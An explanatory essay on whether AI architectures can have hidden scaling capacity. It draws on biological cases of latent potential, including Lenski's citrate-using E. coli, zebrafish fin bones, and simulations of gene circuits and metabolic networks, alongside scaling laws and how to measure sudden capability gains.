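# Hidden capacity to scale in AI architectures, and what biology suggests about sudden gains

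## The question, and the ideas from biology and machine learning it needs

A design has hidden scaling capacity if it could gain much more from added size, data or computing power than it has so far, but some other condition it needs is missing. A bacterium, a fish or an artificial intelligence (AI) program can look ordinary, or even inferior to its rivals, until a later change lets it improve far beyond them. Biologists have studied such cases for decades, and there are several in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve by training on data.

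Suppose two designs for an AI system get the same score on every test their developers run. The developers then make one small change to both, perhaps a new way of rescaling the signals inside the system. One design gets a few percent better and the other improves fifty-fold. The question is whether anyone could have predicted that difference before the change was made.

The answer matters because developers and governments decide on precautions largely from tests of a system in its current form. If two designs with equal scores can differ fifty-fold in their prospects, those tests give too little warning. If a small extra experiment could have told the two designs apart, testers should run it. Releases on this scale may also be so rare that forecasters can mostly ignore them.

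### Designs, compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a program in which layers of simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, until the output is good. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which sets the kinds of layers and how they connect. The training setup is everything else that shapes what the network learns, including the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the batch size (how many examples the network processes between adjustments) and any later training stages. Later stages change language models so much that a model that has had only its first, general training on text has its own name, "base model". Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model.

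A releasing change is the later modification, resource or environment that lets hidden capacity show. It can be part of the architecture, part of the training setup, or neither. An architecture might lack only a suitable optimizer, or only a computer big enough to run it.

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a network's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. The usual form is a power law,

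$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b},$$

where $C$ is compute, $L$ is the error, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. For the present question the exponent $b$ is the part to watch. Suppose, with invented numbers and a floor of zero, that two designs both make 20% errors at one unit of compute, and that their exponents are 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the compute brings them to 18.7% and 17.4%. On a test of 500 questions that gap, a little over one point, is smaller than the sampling error on either score, and a sensible team would call it a tie. At a thousand units the errors are 10% and 5%. The flatter design would need a million units to reach 5%, a thousand times what the steeper one used. (Researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain: how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one.)

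The only releasing change in this example was more compute. The exponents differed from the start, but a run at twice the size was too small to reveal the difference.

### Evolvability and its relatives

Evolvability is biologists' word for a design's prospects, as opposed to its present performance. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, traced the word to a 1931 essay by the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, although it is usually credited to the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1988. Thomson listed it among nine characteristics of living things, alongside growth and multiplication, and meant only that life is able to evolve. For a long time afterwards, the word was used more in computing than in biology. Of the 154 papers from the 1980s in which Crother and Murray found it, four dealt strictly with biological systems and the rest concerned machine learning.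 Conrad, who worked across both fields, argued that engineers build digital computers for programmability at the expense of efficiency and evolvability.

Dawkins added a comparison between sets of developmental rules. His "Blind Watchmaker" program grew simple drawn creatures from rules that stood in for embryology, and some sets of rules easily produced shapes that others could hardly produce at all. This made evolvability a matter of degree. A report from a 1988 workshop in Berlin, co-written by Dawkins, described evolvability as being "good at evolving", which is a much stronger property than being able to evolve.

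Biologists have never settled on one definition of evolvability. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, a 2012 paper, sets out several rival definitions. One school ties evolvability to the genetic variation a population contains now, another to the adaptive variants its genetic system could produce. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, treat the difference as partly one of timescale. Over a few generations, a population responds to selection with the variation it already has. Over longer periods, the variation its development could generate matters more, whether or not any of it is visible today. They regard evolvability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass that has never broken. The definition in *The causes of evolvability and their evolution*, a 2019 review, includes the further requirement that the variation be adaptive.

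A sense close to that last one fits the question about AI designs. From here on, evolvability means how readily a system produces useful new variants when something alters it, as distinct from how well it performs now. A design that yields a thousand different broken variants varies a great deal but has poor evolvability. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, criticized most studies of evolvability for measuring the range of variants without separating the potentially useful ones from the useless. Anyone who tests AI designs by how much they change under modification could make the same mistake.

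Four further terms come from the same literature.

Exaptation is the use of a trait for something other than what natural selection shaped it for. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word in *Exaptation* and took one of their examples from Darwin. The unfused joints in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles also have them, even though they hatch from eggs. In the best-known case, feathers first provided insulation and later helped birds fly, though Gould and Vrba presented this history as a common scenario without endorsing it. The 2022 review *Adaptation and Exaptation* adds the mammalian ear, which has two small bones that evolved from reptilian jaw bones. A trait seldom suits its new use perfectly. In this account, selection kept reshaping feathers for flight after they began to help birds fly, so a long period of gradual change can follow a sudden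 change of use.

Modularity is organization into parts that can change with little effect on one another. Pélabon and colleagues compare two families of fish. Cichlids vary far more in their feeding apparatus than the Centrarchidae do, possibly because a developmental change let the upper and lower jaws in their throats move independently.

John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner's theory of facilitated variation holds that organisms are built in a way that lets small random mutations often produce large, workable changes. Their main example is the beaks of Darwin's finches. *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) cites experiments suggesting that a nutcracker beak did not need a great many tiny steps to evolve, even though the upper beak, lower beak, skull and muscles all had to change together. Embryos of a large-beaked finch produce a signaling protein, Bmp, earlier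 and in greater amounts than embryos of a small-beaked one. When the experimenters added Bmp to the developing face of a chick, the growth process coordinated the changes, and the chick grew a deep, broad beak whose parts fitted each other and the head.

The mechanism behind this, which Gerhart and Kirschner call weak regulatory linkage, explains how a small releasing change can have a large effect. In many biological processes, the responding part can already produce its whole complex output but inhibits itself, and the outside signal only removes the inhibition. For example, the group of cells that sets off the growth of the nervous system secretes a few substances that block an inhibitor, and the neighboring cells then build nervous tissue by themselves. Embryologists once assumed that the group must send its neighbors detailed instructions. Because the signal carries almost no information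 about what follows, nobody could estimate the size of the result by studying the signal.

Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect until the genes or the environment change. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, trace the understanding of its molecular basis to work on Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Under stress, Hsp90 stops masking differences among fruit flies, and flies of many odd shapes appear. They also describe a direct test of whether cryptic variation helps populations adapt. Researchers let mutations accumulate in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, in bacteria, under conditions where the mutations did not affect its function, and then selected for green fluorescence. The populations with the hidden mutations evolved new forms faster and reached higher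 fitness than populations without them, and they did so by different routes. Knowing which populations had hidden mutations would have helped an observer predict which group would adapt faster, but not how any one population would evolve.

An older experiment is an even closer parallel to the two designs with equal scores. In the 1940s and 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington treated fruit-fly pupae with ether, which can turn a fly's balancing organs into a second pair of wings, and kept breeding from the flies that responded. *Beyond Darwin* (Kirschner, 2013) recounts that the population eventually grew four wings without ether. Gerhart and Kirschner add that inherited changes of this kind arose only in genetically mixed populations. An inbred population can look just like a mixed one but have no genetic variation for selection to act on.

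### Three meanings of hidden capacity, and one non-meaning

"This design had hidden capacity" can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

Hidden capacity can mean that an ability is present but not expressed. The embryonic cells that need only the removal of an inhibitor are one example, and another would be a language model that can solve a problem but does so only when the request takes a certain form. The change that releases the ability adds very little. A tester might find the ability by varying the test conditions, without improving the system at all.

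Hidden capacity can mean that the design has a steeper scaling curve in a range that small tests do not reach. In the worked example above, the network with 5% errors does not exist until someone trains it, so even clever questioning of the small version would not reveal the larger network's abilities. A tester can instead train several sizes and fit the curve, with the usual risk that the curve bends at larger sizes.

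Or it can mean that the design is unusually easy to improve further, in the sense that many of the designs one small modification away from it are good. This is evolvability proper. A scaling curve is a poor guide to it, since the curve holds the design fixed while compute grows. Measuring evolvability requires making many modifications and testing the results, and a highly evolvable design could still have an ordinary scaling exponent.

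The distinctions are less clear in practice. A language model that improves unusually much with further training may already have had the skill or may just learn quickly, and finding out which can take considerable work.

Hidden capacity should not simply mean that a design later succeeded. Anything that happened was possible beforehand, so someone who calls every success latent after the fact can never be wrong and has predicted nothing. Gould and Vrba allowed that feathers on a running dinosaur were potential exaptations for flight, and called such unrealized cases preaptations, but said that one sees them that way only "with the hindsight of history". Failure to change is just as hard to interpret. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in shape since the Jurassic, and Pélabon and colleagues list as unresolved whether natural selection kept them as they were or whether they had little capacity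 to change.

A claim of hidden capacity is useful when it includes a comparison with a rival design that received the same releasing change and gained much less. The claim is stronger if we can identify a property that the successful design had before the change and the rival lacked.

### Why there should be any hidden capacity

Such hidden capacity is a puzzle in biology because natural selection favors what helps an organism now and cannot build a trait because descendants will find a use for it. Some biologists had nonetheless argued that genomes contain so much repeated DNA because evolution needs spare copies to work on later. Gould and Vrba agreed that the later uses were vitally important but objected that they "simply cannot be the cause of its existence". Parter and colleagues stated the problem more generally, writing that it is unclear how selection in a present environment could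 lead to designs that make useful change more likely in future ones.

Gerhart and Kirschner answer that the capacity is a by-product of traits that help organisms cope with fluctuating conditions during their own lives. There are other answers. For example, in a 2025 experiment described by Li and colleagues, repeated switches of environment favored bacteria that could change quickly.

The puzzle is milder for AI because engineers can look ahead. A laboratory may adopt an architecture because it expects the design to do well at a larger size. But laboratories also keep or discard designs based on their current benchmark scores, and to that extent they choose much as natural selection does. Any capacity for later gains that survives this process does so by luck or as a side effect of something else.

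### How large is a jump?

A discontinuity is a single step far above the past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score rose two points a year for a decade and then ten points in one release, that release equaled five years of earlier progress.

The figure depends, sometimes absurdly, on the quantity one measures. In a hypothetical series of AI systems that carry out tasks step by step, accuracy per step rises from 90% to 94% over four years, one point a year, and then a new system reaches 97%. That is three years of progress at once. Over the same four years, the chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake rises from about 0.003% to 0.2%, or roughly 0.05 percentage points a year, and the new system raises it to 4.8%. By this measure, the release is worth about ninety years of progress. If the same chance is measured on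 a logarithmic scale, the release is worth a little under three years.

All of these figures are correct, and someone who needs the hundred-step task done has good reason to care about the ninety. But the significance of "fifty-fold" in the opening question also depends on what is measured. A design that needs fifty times less compute for the same error is an enormous advance, while one that goes from solving 0.1% of a hard test to solving 5% may have improved only modestly in underlying ability. A claim that a gain was abrupt means little unless we know which quantity was measured and how it was changing before.

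With that in hand, one can put the same four questions to a bacterium and to a language model:

1. What was already in place before the gain, and did the rivals have it too?
2. What released it: a further modification of the design, a new resource such as compute, or a new environment?
3. How abrupt was the gain, in which quantity and against what earlier trend?
4. Could a test have shown the capacity earlier, using only what people knew and could afford at the time?

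## Bacteria that could use citrate only after earlier mutations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. Every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. The laboratory freezes a sample of every population every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can restart the experiment from any of these samples.

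The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which they cannot eat when oxygen is present. Microbiologists treat this inability as a defining trait of the species. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traced the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor added it to help penicillin kill bacteria. Later laboratories copied the recipe for other purposes and never lowered the amount.

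On glucose, all twelve populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. For more than 30,000 generations, none grew on citrate. In January 2003, one flask turned cloudy. Cloudiness had always meant contamination, so the researchers threw the culture away and restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new culture was cloudy too, and this time tests showed that the cells descended from Lenski's original strain and were living on citrate.

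*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) divides the history of the trait into three stages. In potentiation, earlier mutations built up hidden capacity by producing a genetic background from which citrate use could evolve. In actualization, a further mutation released that capacity, producing a very weak form of the trait by about generation 31,500. In refinement, more mutations improved the trait until citrate could feed a much larger population.

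### How a duplicated gene switched on the transporter

*E. coli* already had almost everything it needed to use citrate. It breaks down citrate inside the cell as part of its normal metabolism, and its *citT* gene encodes a protein that carries citrate in through the membrane. The cell uses that protein for fermentation without oxygen. When oxygen is present, the gene is off because its promoter (the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is turned on) is inactive.

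Blount and colleagues sequenced 29 genomes from the population. All nine citrate users, and none of the others, had at least one extra copy of a segment of about 2,900 DNA letters that contains *citT*. The extra copy sat directly beside the original, which placed one copy of *citT* behind a neighboring gene's promoter that is active when oxygen is present. This is a clear case of exaptation, because the transporter protein did not change but cells could now make it in the presence of oxygen.

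To check this, the researchers inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a bacterium from generation 32,000 that could not yet use citrate. It then grew on citrate, but barely. Growth began more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out and was brief and erratic, so it was of little use in an experiment where the bacteria were transferred to a new flask every 24 hours.

Strong growth on citrate came from refinement. Later citrate users carried up to nine copies of the arrangement, and Blount and colleagues showed that many copies could account for this growth. Later work attributed it mainly to a mutation that switched on a second transporter gene, *dctA*. The *citT* protein expels a molecule such as succinate for each citrate it brings in, and the *dctA* protein recovers the succinate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) reports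 that strains rebuilt with just these two changes could use all the citrate in the medium. If two mutations are enough, it is odd that the bacteria took fifteen years to evolve this ability.

### Three thousand replays

The wait had two obvious explanations. The actualizing mutation might be extremely rare, with the same tiny chance of occurring at any time, or earlier mutations might have raised its chance of success. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in a 2008 paper that is also a chapter of Blount's dissertation. They thawed bacteria that could not use citrate, taken from many points in the population's past, and let them evolve again. If rarity were the only reason for the wait, bacteria from every generation should evolve the trait equally often.

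| Experiment | Conditions | Replays | Regained citrate use | Starting generations of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Daily transfers as in the original, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
| Second | Plates with citrate as the only food, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Third | Plates with citrate as the only food, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

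All 17 successes came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. None of the 852 replays that began with earlier bacteria, including the founding strain, succeeded. The third experiment is not convincing alone, because a pattern at least as strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but for the three experiments combined that probability is below one in 10,000.

The later bacteria's increased chance of mutating was specific to citrate use. Blount and colleagues measured how often a different mutation, one that restores the use of the sugar arabinose, occurred in the founding strain and in potentiated bacteria, and the rates were within 1% of each other. Mutations to citrate use were still very rare. In new tests of bacteria already known to be potentiated, 2 of 280 cultures produced citrate users, or fewer than one mutation per trillion cell divisions.

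A 2012 genome analysis showed that the population had split into three coexisting branches by generation 20,000. In the branch where citrate use later arose, 8 of the 37 replayed bacteria evolved the trait again, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and one in the successful branch.

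To support a claim of hidden capacity, they also had to test the same change in other bacteria. They put many copies of the active *citT* arrangement into the founding strain and one bacterium from each of the three branches. All four grew on citrate, but three grew slowly and erratically, and only the one from the successful branch grew fast and reliably.

The change that released citrate use could also take several forms. Among 19 bacteria that regained citrate use in the laboratory, eight had duplications of *citT*, each with different boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted beside the gene, carrying a promoter. The others had larger rearrangements or a deletion. The potentiated bacteria could all benefit from an active transporter, whichever mutation activated it.

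### Citrate users in weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged the idea that citrate use was a rare innovation. They expected that bacteria selected directly for growth on citrate would soon produce the same class of mutants. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) report that citrate users arose within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only carbon source. When the team followed Lenski's procedure but moved the cultures once a week instead of once a day, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers.

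Their explanation is that duplications are very common in bacteria but also easily lost. Under daily transfers, a cell with extra copies of *citT* benefits for only part of each day, so selection keeps reversing direction. They also attribute the delay to the founding strain. Lenski used *E. coli* B, in which a broken gene keeps *dctA* switched off, so his bacteria needed a second mutation that the common laboratory strain K-12 does not need. Minnich and Hovde estimate the odds of both mutations together at about one in $10^{14}$, and estimate that the experiment had gone through close to $10^{14}$ cells by generation 33,000. By these estimates, earlier mutations are not needed to explain the long wait.

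The calculation can explain a long wait, but it implies that bacteria from every generation had the same chance of evolving citrate use, and the replays contradict that. Direct selection can't be the whole answer either, because Blount's plates also offered only citrate as food, and more than eight trillion cells of the founding strain produced no citrate user on them. The third experiment had far fewer successes than Blount had expected from the results of the second, so details of procedure evidently matter a great deal.

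Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) replied with a more direct measurement in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They inserted one active copy of *citT* into bacteria from many stages of the experiment and had each compete against the same bacterium with an empty insert in the original medium. In the founding strain and its early descendants, the active gene raised fitness by around 1.7%, though the uncertainty range extended down to zero. In typical bacteria from generations 10,000 to 20,000 of the lineage that eventually succeeded, it lowered fitness by about 5%. By generations 25,000 to 27,000 it made little difference, and from generation 29,000 it gave an advantage of 2.4%.

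So the founding strain may have had the potential from the first day, lost it while adapting to glucose, and recovered it later. The early advantage had no practical effect because mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a larger one, and cells with those mutations would have driven out any weak citrate user. By generation 29,000, progress on glucose had slowed so much that a 2.4% improvement was among the best left. Potentiation therefore depended partly on how beneficial the competing mutations were.

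One helpful mutation altered *gltA*, a gene for a central metabolic enzyme. It was useful for growth on acetate, a waste product that the bacteria take up again, and not for using the citrate in the medium. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, this mutation helped save the weak citrate trait from extinction. Leon and colleagues add that when researchers removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became highly harmful.

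Leon and colleagues attribute the rapid results to starvation. When its neighbors cannot grow at all, a cell that gets even a little out of citrate has an enormous advantage, whatever its other mutations. This seems right, and it settles most of the dispute. *E. coli* can acquire citrate use in weeks if its survival depends on citrate, but the same change took fifteen years in flasks where selection favored fast growth on glucose. A waiting time measured under one kind of selection is therefore a poor guide to the waiting time under another. This does not explain why only the later bacteria succeeded on Blount's plates, where there were no glucose specialists to compete with. Some of the potentiation probably lay in how well the cells could handle citrate once it was inside them.

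### How sudden it was, and who could have known

All twelve populations inherited the silent transporter and the machinery to digest citrate. They also shared some of the later mutations. Leon and colleagues suspect that several changes to central metabolism affected the outcome, and these occurred in nearly all the populations. The citrate had been in the flasks from the start, so the ability to use it came from a change in the genome.

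The cloudiness of the culture rose within days to about ten times that of the other populations. This jump can't be converted into years of earlier progress, because the maximum density of cells had been falling in all twelve populations as the cells grew larger. The actualizing mutation, however, raised competitive fitness by only about 2%. Its carriers spent roughly eight months as a minority, rising to 19% of the population and falling back to about 1%, before refinement let them take over. Testing for weak citrate use every 500 generations would have given some warning.

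Before the actualizing mutation, one could have predicted in a general way that citrate use might evolve. The geneticist Barry Hall had obtained a citrate-using mutant of K-12 in 1982, six years before Lenski's experiment began, and Minnich and Hovde note that it took him 14 days. But nobody could have told from his result which population would change, or when. Replays do provide this kind of information, but only about one in 190 succeeds, so many are needed, and these replays compared the population with its own past, not with the other eleven. The method of Leon and colleagues gives a much clearer result from a simple competition, but only if the researcher already knows what the releasing change will be.

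### Two controlled tests of evolvability

The citrate case is a single event that researchers analyzed afterwards. In two other experiments, researchers set out to create a difference in evolvability or to select for one.

The first is the yellow-to-green protein experiment, in which populations with cryptic variation adapted faster and by different routes. Li and colleagues add that the populations without it tended to converge on the same few changes. A related experiment began with strong selection for yellow, which produced proteins that folded more reliably and so tolerated more mutations. These proteins also acquired a new color more quickly.

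Spare genetic material can let bacteria hold more variation without helping them adapt faster. Li and colleagues also describe bacteria that researchers built with either one or two copies of a fluorescent-protein gene and then selected for a change of color. The two-copy bacteria accumulated more mutations, as expected from theory, but did not consistently reach the new color sooner, often because one copy broke down before it could become useful.

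The other experiment, which Barnett, Meister and Rainey published in 2025, selected for evolvability itself. They required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states, and selected lineages for their ability to keep doing so. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene, and mutations then occurred very easily at that spot. These mutations worked as a reversible switch, so the bacteria could adapt again each time conditions changed. Li and colleagues regard this as proof that natural selection can favor evolvability directly.

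This kind of capacity is much easier to test for than the citrate kind, because a researcher can read the repeat in the DNA and count how often the switch flips. But selection could build it only because the same two demands kept recurring. Nothing in Lenski's flasks had ever required the bacteria to eat citrate, so no comparable process could have prepared them for it.

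## Fish fins, gene circuits and metabolism with unused potential

A single mutation can give a zebrafish two additional long bones in its front fin, with joints and muscle attachments, even though zebrafish did not evolve to grow arms.

### A fin with part of a forearm

Zebrafish are teleosts, a group of about 30,000 species that includes salmon, eels and goldfish. The skeleton inside a teleost's front fin is just a row of short bones lying side by side. None of them connect end to end, and the muscles run past them from the shoulder to the fin rays. In the limbs of land vertebrates, long bones meet end to end at joints, and muscles attach to them.

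M. Brent Hawkins, Katrin Henke, Matthew Harris and colleagues were looking for any mutation that changed the fin skeleton. *Can a fin become a limb?* (2021) describes how Henke randomly mutated zebrafish DNA, picked out fish with unusual skeletons and traced each change to a gene. The extra bones came from mutations in either of two genes, *waslb* and *vav2*, which nobody had previously linked to body layout. In *A Simple Genetic Change Adds Limb-Like Bones to Zebrafish Fins*, Olena (2021) describes the *waslb* mutation as a gain of function, meaning it gives the gene extra or new activity.

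Both mutations raised the activity of a third gene, *hoxa11b*. Hox genes mark out regions along the body and the limbs, and mice without the Hox11 group do not fully form the two forearm bones. *The functional roles of zebrafish HoxA- and HoxD-related clusters* reports that further mutations disabling three Hox11 genes can suppress altered fin skeletons of this kind, so the link to the fin is more than a correlation.

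A random mutation in one gene cannot create the instructions for a bone, a joint and a muscle attachment, so the fish must already have had nearly everything it needed to make them. The new bones also depend on the same group of genes as a forearm and grow in the same middle stretch of the appendage, which would be an odd coincidence if fish and land vertebrates had evolved the program separately. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the common ancestor of the two groups, more than 400 million years ago, could already form limb-like structures, and that teleosts kept the ability in a latent state.

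The word "latent" could mislead here. Mutations disable genes that have no function, and 400 million years is far more time than that takes, so the Hox11 genes must have kept a function in the fin. Hawkins suggests that they mark out its middle region, as they do in limbs. The zebrafish has machinery for building fins that makes more parts when something increases its activity, so it probably has no stored plan for a limb. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* reports that shark fins have a late phase of Hox activity like the one in limbs, and that teleosts have probably lost this part of the old program.

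### Why a small change can produce a working part

The fin illustrates Gerhart and Kirschner's theory of facilitated variation well. The theory starts from conserved core processes, the basic machinery of cells and embryos that animals have reused with little change for more than 500 million years. Gerhart and Kirschner note that 79% of mouse genes have counterparts in bacteria, plants, fungi or animals only distantly related to vertebrates. Most changes to the working parts of such genes are lethal, so evolution has mostly altered when, where and how strongly animals use them.

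Weak regulatory linkage makes those alterations easy. Many proteins flip between an active and an inactive form by themselves, and a regulating molecule only holds them in one form. It attaches well away from the part of the protein that carries out its function, so a new regulator does not have to fit the machinery it controls. Whole processes can be just as loosely linked to their regulators. In the zebrafish, two genes with no known role in limb development could raise the activity of *hoxa11b*, and the existing growth process carried out the remaining steps.

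Exploratory processes make many attempts and keep the ones that work. Growing blood vessels sprout toward tissue that is short of oxygen. Embryos produce more nerve cells than they need, then lose those that find no target. Neither process needs a new plan when a bone changes its size or position. A similar process probably explains how muscles came to attach to bones that other teleosts lack.

But the theory also includes the claim that workable changes are common, and the fin isn't evidence for that. A screen that picks out the most interesting fish provides little information about the rest, which are also needed to estimate how common workable changes are.

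### Stories told after the fact

Biologists often study exaptation by starting with a trait that acquired a second use, such as the feather, and working back to its first. This method misses traits that could have acquired a second use but never did, so nobody knows whether feathers are typical. It can also be hard to tell how a single trait acquired its second use. Butterflies make the eyespots on their wings with a gene circuit that patterns insect wings in general. *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2014) points out that the ancestral circuit may already have been able to work in the new place, or may have gained that ability as the eyespots evolved. Li and colleagues say that evolutionary biology had to infer processes from their finished products for most of its history.

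One way around the problem is to disturb a living system and see what appears. Hawkins and colleagues did this and found bones they would not have expected from any account of fin evolution. Their claim about the common ancestor is still a historical inference. The other way is to list every variant, including the useless ones, and count them. This is impractical with living things except on a very small scale, so biologists have mostly done it with computer models.

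### Sixteen million gene circuits

Payne and Wagner analyzed every possible circuit of three genes in a model where each gene is either on or off. For each gene, a table gives its next state for each of the eight combinations of current states. The three tables have 24 on-or-off entries in total, so there are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, possible circuits.

An outside signal sets the starting state, and the circuit then changes step by step until it settles into a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle. In this model, a function is a starting state and the fixed pattern it leads to. For example, a circuit might start with every gene off and end with only the third gene on. To find the circuit's latent phenotypes, Payne and Wagner started it from every state that plays no part in its function. Any new pattern or cycle it settled into was latent, because the circuit could already produce it even though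 it was outside the circuit's function.

Among circuits whose only required function was to keep a pattern unchanged, 88% had at least one latent phenotype. The share was 61% among circuits that only had to turn one pattern into another.

These percentages follow from a short count. A circuit has no latent phenotype only if all eight starting states lead to the same pattern, and for any given pattern exactly $8^6$, or 262,144, circuits behave like this. They make up one eighth of the 2,097,152 circuits that keep the pattern unchanged, and 39% of the 672,592 that also reach it from one other given state. Filling in the tables at random, subject only to the required function, gives the same figures, so no special history is needed to explain latent abilities in these circuits. The result is limited because it gives every circuit equal weight, which evolution does not, and because a real cell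 may never be in some of the eight starting states.

A single circuit usually has few latent phenotypes, but the circuits that preserve a given pattern together have 2,372. A population can reach any of these circuits one mutation at a time without ever disturbing the main function. Two lineages could therefore do the same job equally well for a long time while drifting toward quite different latent abilities.

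A circuit's robustness only weakly predicted how many latent phenotypes it had. Payne and Wagner measured robustness by counting the single mutations that leave a circuit's functions intact. In the example they report in detail, the rank correlation between robustness and the number of latent phenotypes was 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.25 with a measure that also accounted for how well connected the circuit's neighbors were. The positive correlation is interesting because, in earlier work on the same circuits, the more robust ones produced fewer new phenotypes by mutation. A latent phenotype needs only a new input to appear, so resistance to mutation does not prevent it.

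### Metabolisms that could live on other foods

Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, did something similar with metabolism, sampling the possible networks because there are far too many to list. They treated a metabolism as a set of chemical reactions chosen from more than 5,000 known ones. Starting with the reactions of *E. coli*, a program swapped reactions in and out at random and rejected any swap that left the network unable to sustain life on glucose alone. To test this, they used a standard calculation of how material flows through the reactions, which shows whether the network can make all 63 of the building blocks that *E. coli* needs. After many swaps, the network was random except that it could sustain life on glucose.

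Barve and Wagner made 500 such networks and tested each on 49 other carbon sources, one at a time. On average, a network could live on 4.86 of these sources. About 96% of the networks could live on at least one, and 187 of the 500 could live on six or more.

Glucose was not unusual. Repeating the procedure with each of the other sources as the required food gave a higher average than glucose for 18 of them. Acetate gave the highest, 9.75, while deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, gave only 0.1. Hosseini and Wagner (2016) later mapped central carbon metabolism exhaustively and again found a high potential for exaptation.

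The 500 glucose networks closely resemble the two AI designs with equal scores. All of them pass the one test used to select them, but some have no further ability, while others could survive on many foods they have never been exposed to. Here measurable properties do help to tell them apart, since networks with more reactions had more of this potential, as did networks that made new cell material faster.

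An unused ability to live on acetate becomes an exaptation only if the organism encounters acetate and benefits from it. The simulations therefore do not show that exaptations "outnumber adaptations several-fold", which The Scientist's *Q & A* reported as a possibility. Quanta Magazine (2013) more carefully described the work as perhaps the first attempt to identify *potential* exaptations comprehensively. Such an unused ability has appeared in at least one real organism. When researchers selected the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* for better growth on the sugar xylose, the resulting strains could also use arabinose, which their ancestors could not.

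The calculation also assumes that every food can get into the cell. Under that assumption, Lenski's bacteria could have lived on citrate from the first day, even though their citrate transporter was silent. Barve and Wagner reply that 84% of *E. coli*'s transporters carry more than one substance, and that which substances they carry can change quickly. This makes the assumption reasonable on average, but one missing part can still keep a real organism from using an ability that the model predicts.

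### What stress releases

Cryptic variation is spread across a population, whereas the unused ability in the fin, the circuits and the metabolic networks belongs to a single organism or design. The best-studied way to release cryptic variation is to weaken Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Cells normally have much more Hsp90 than they need, so slightly faulty versions of other proteins still fold well enough to work. Heat and other stresses damage proteins, which uses up the surplus Hsp90. The faulty versions then fail, and differences between individuals become visible.

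In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist weakened Hsp90 in fruit flies, using mutations and drugs, and some flies developed abnormal wings, eyes and legs. The abnormalities differed from strain to strain. After selective breeding, they persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90. Later work raised the possibility that low Hsp90 causes new mutations by allowing mobile pieces of DNA to move within the genome. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* argues that this takes a much larger loss of Hsp90, and that halving its activity, as Rutherford and Lindquist did, only reveals existing genetic differences.

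In *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution*, Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues (2013) tested whether any of this matters outside the laboratory by studying a Mexican fish, *Astyanax mexicanus*, which has a sighted form in rivers and an eyeless form in caves. They raised river fish with a drug that blocks Hsp90. The standard deviation of eye size rose by 83%, and some fish had larger or smaller eyes than any in untreated broods. The drug had no such effect on an inbred strain of zebrafish, so it does not deform eyes by itself. The researchers then bred from the treated fish with the smallest eyes. Many of the offspring, raised without the drug, had smaller eyes than any untreated river fish.

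In nature, low salt could have a similar effect to the drug, since cave water contains far less dissolved salt than river water. River fish raised in water with similarly low salt showed a stress response, and the standard deviation of their eye size rose by 50%. In cave fish, the drug made the eye sockets smaller but no more variable, as one would expect if selection had already removed the variants for large eyes. Cryptic variation therefore probably sped up the loss of eyes, but the evidence is indirect because today's river fish have to stand in for the ancestors that entered the caves. Blocking Hsp90 did not make body size more variable, so it does not release variation in every trait.

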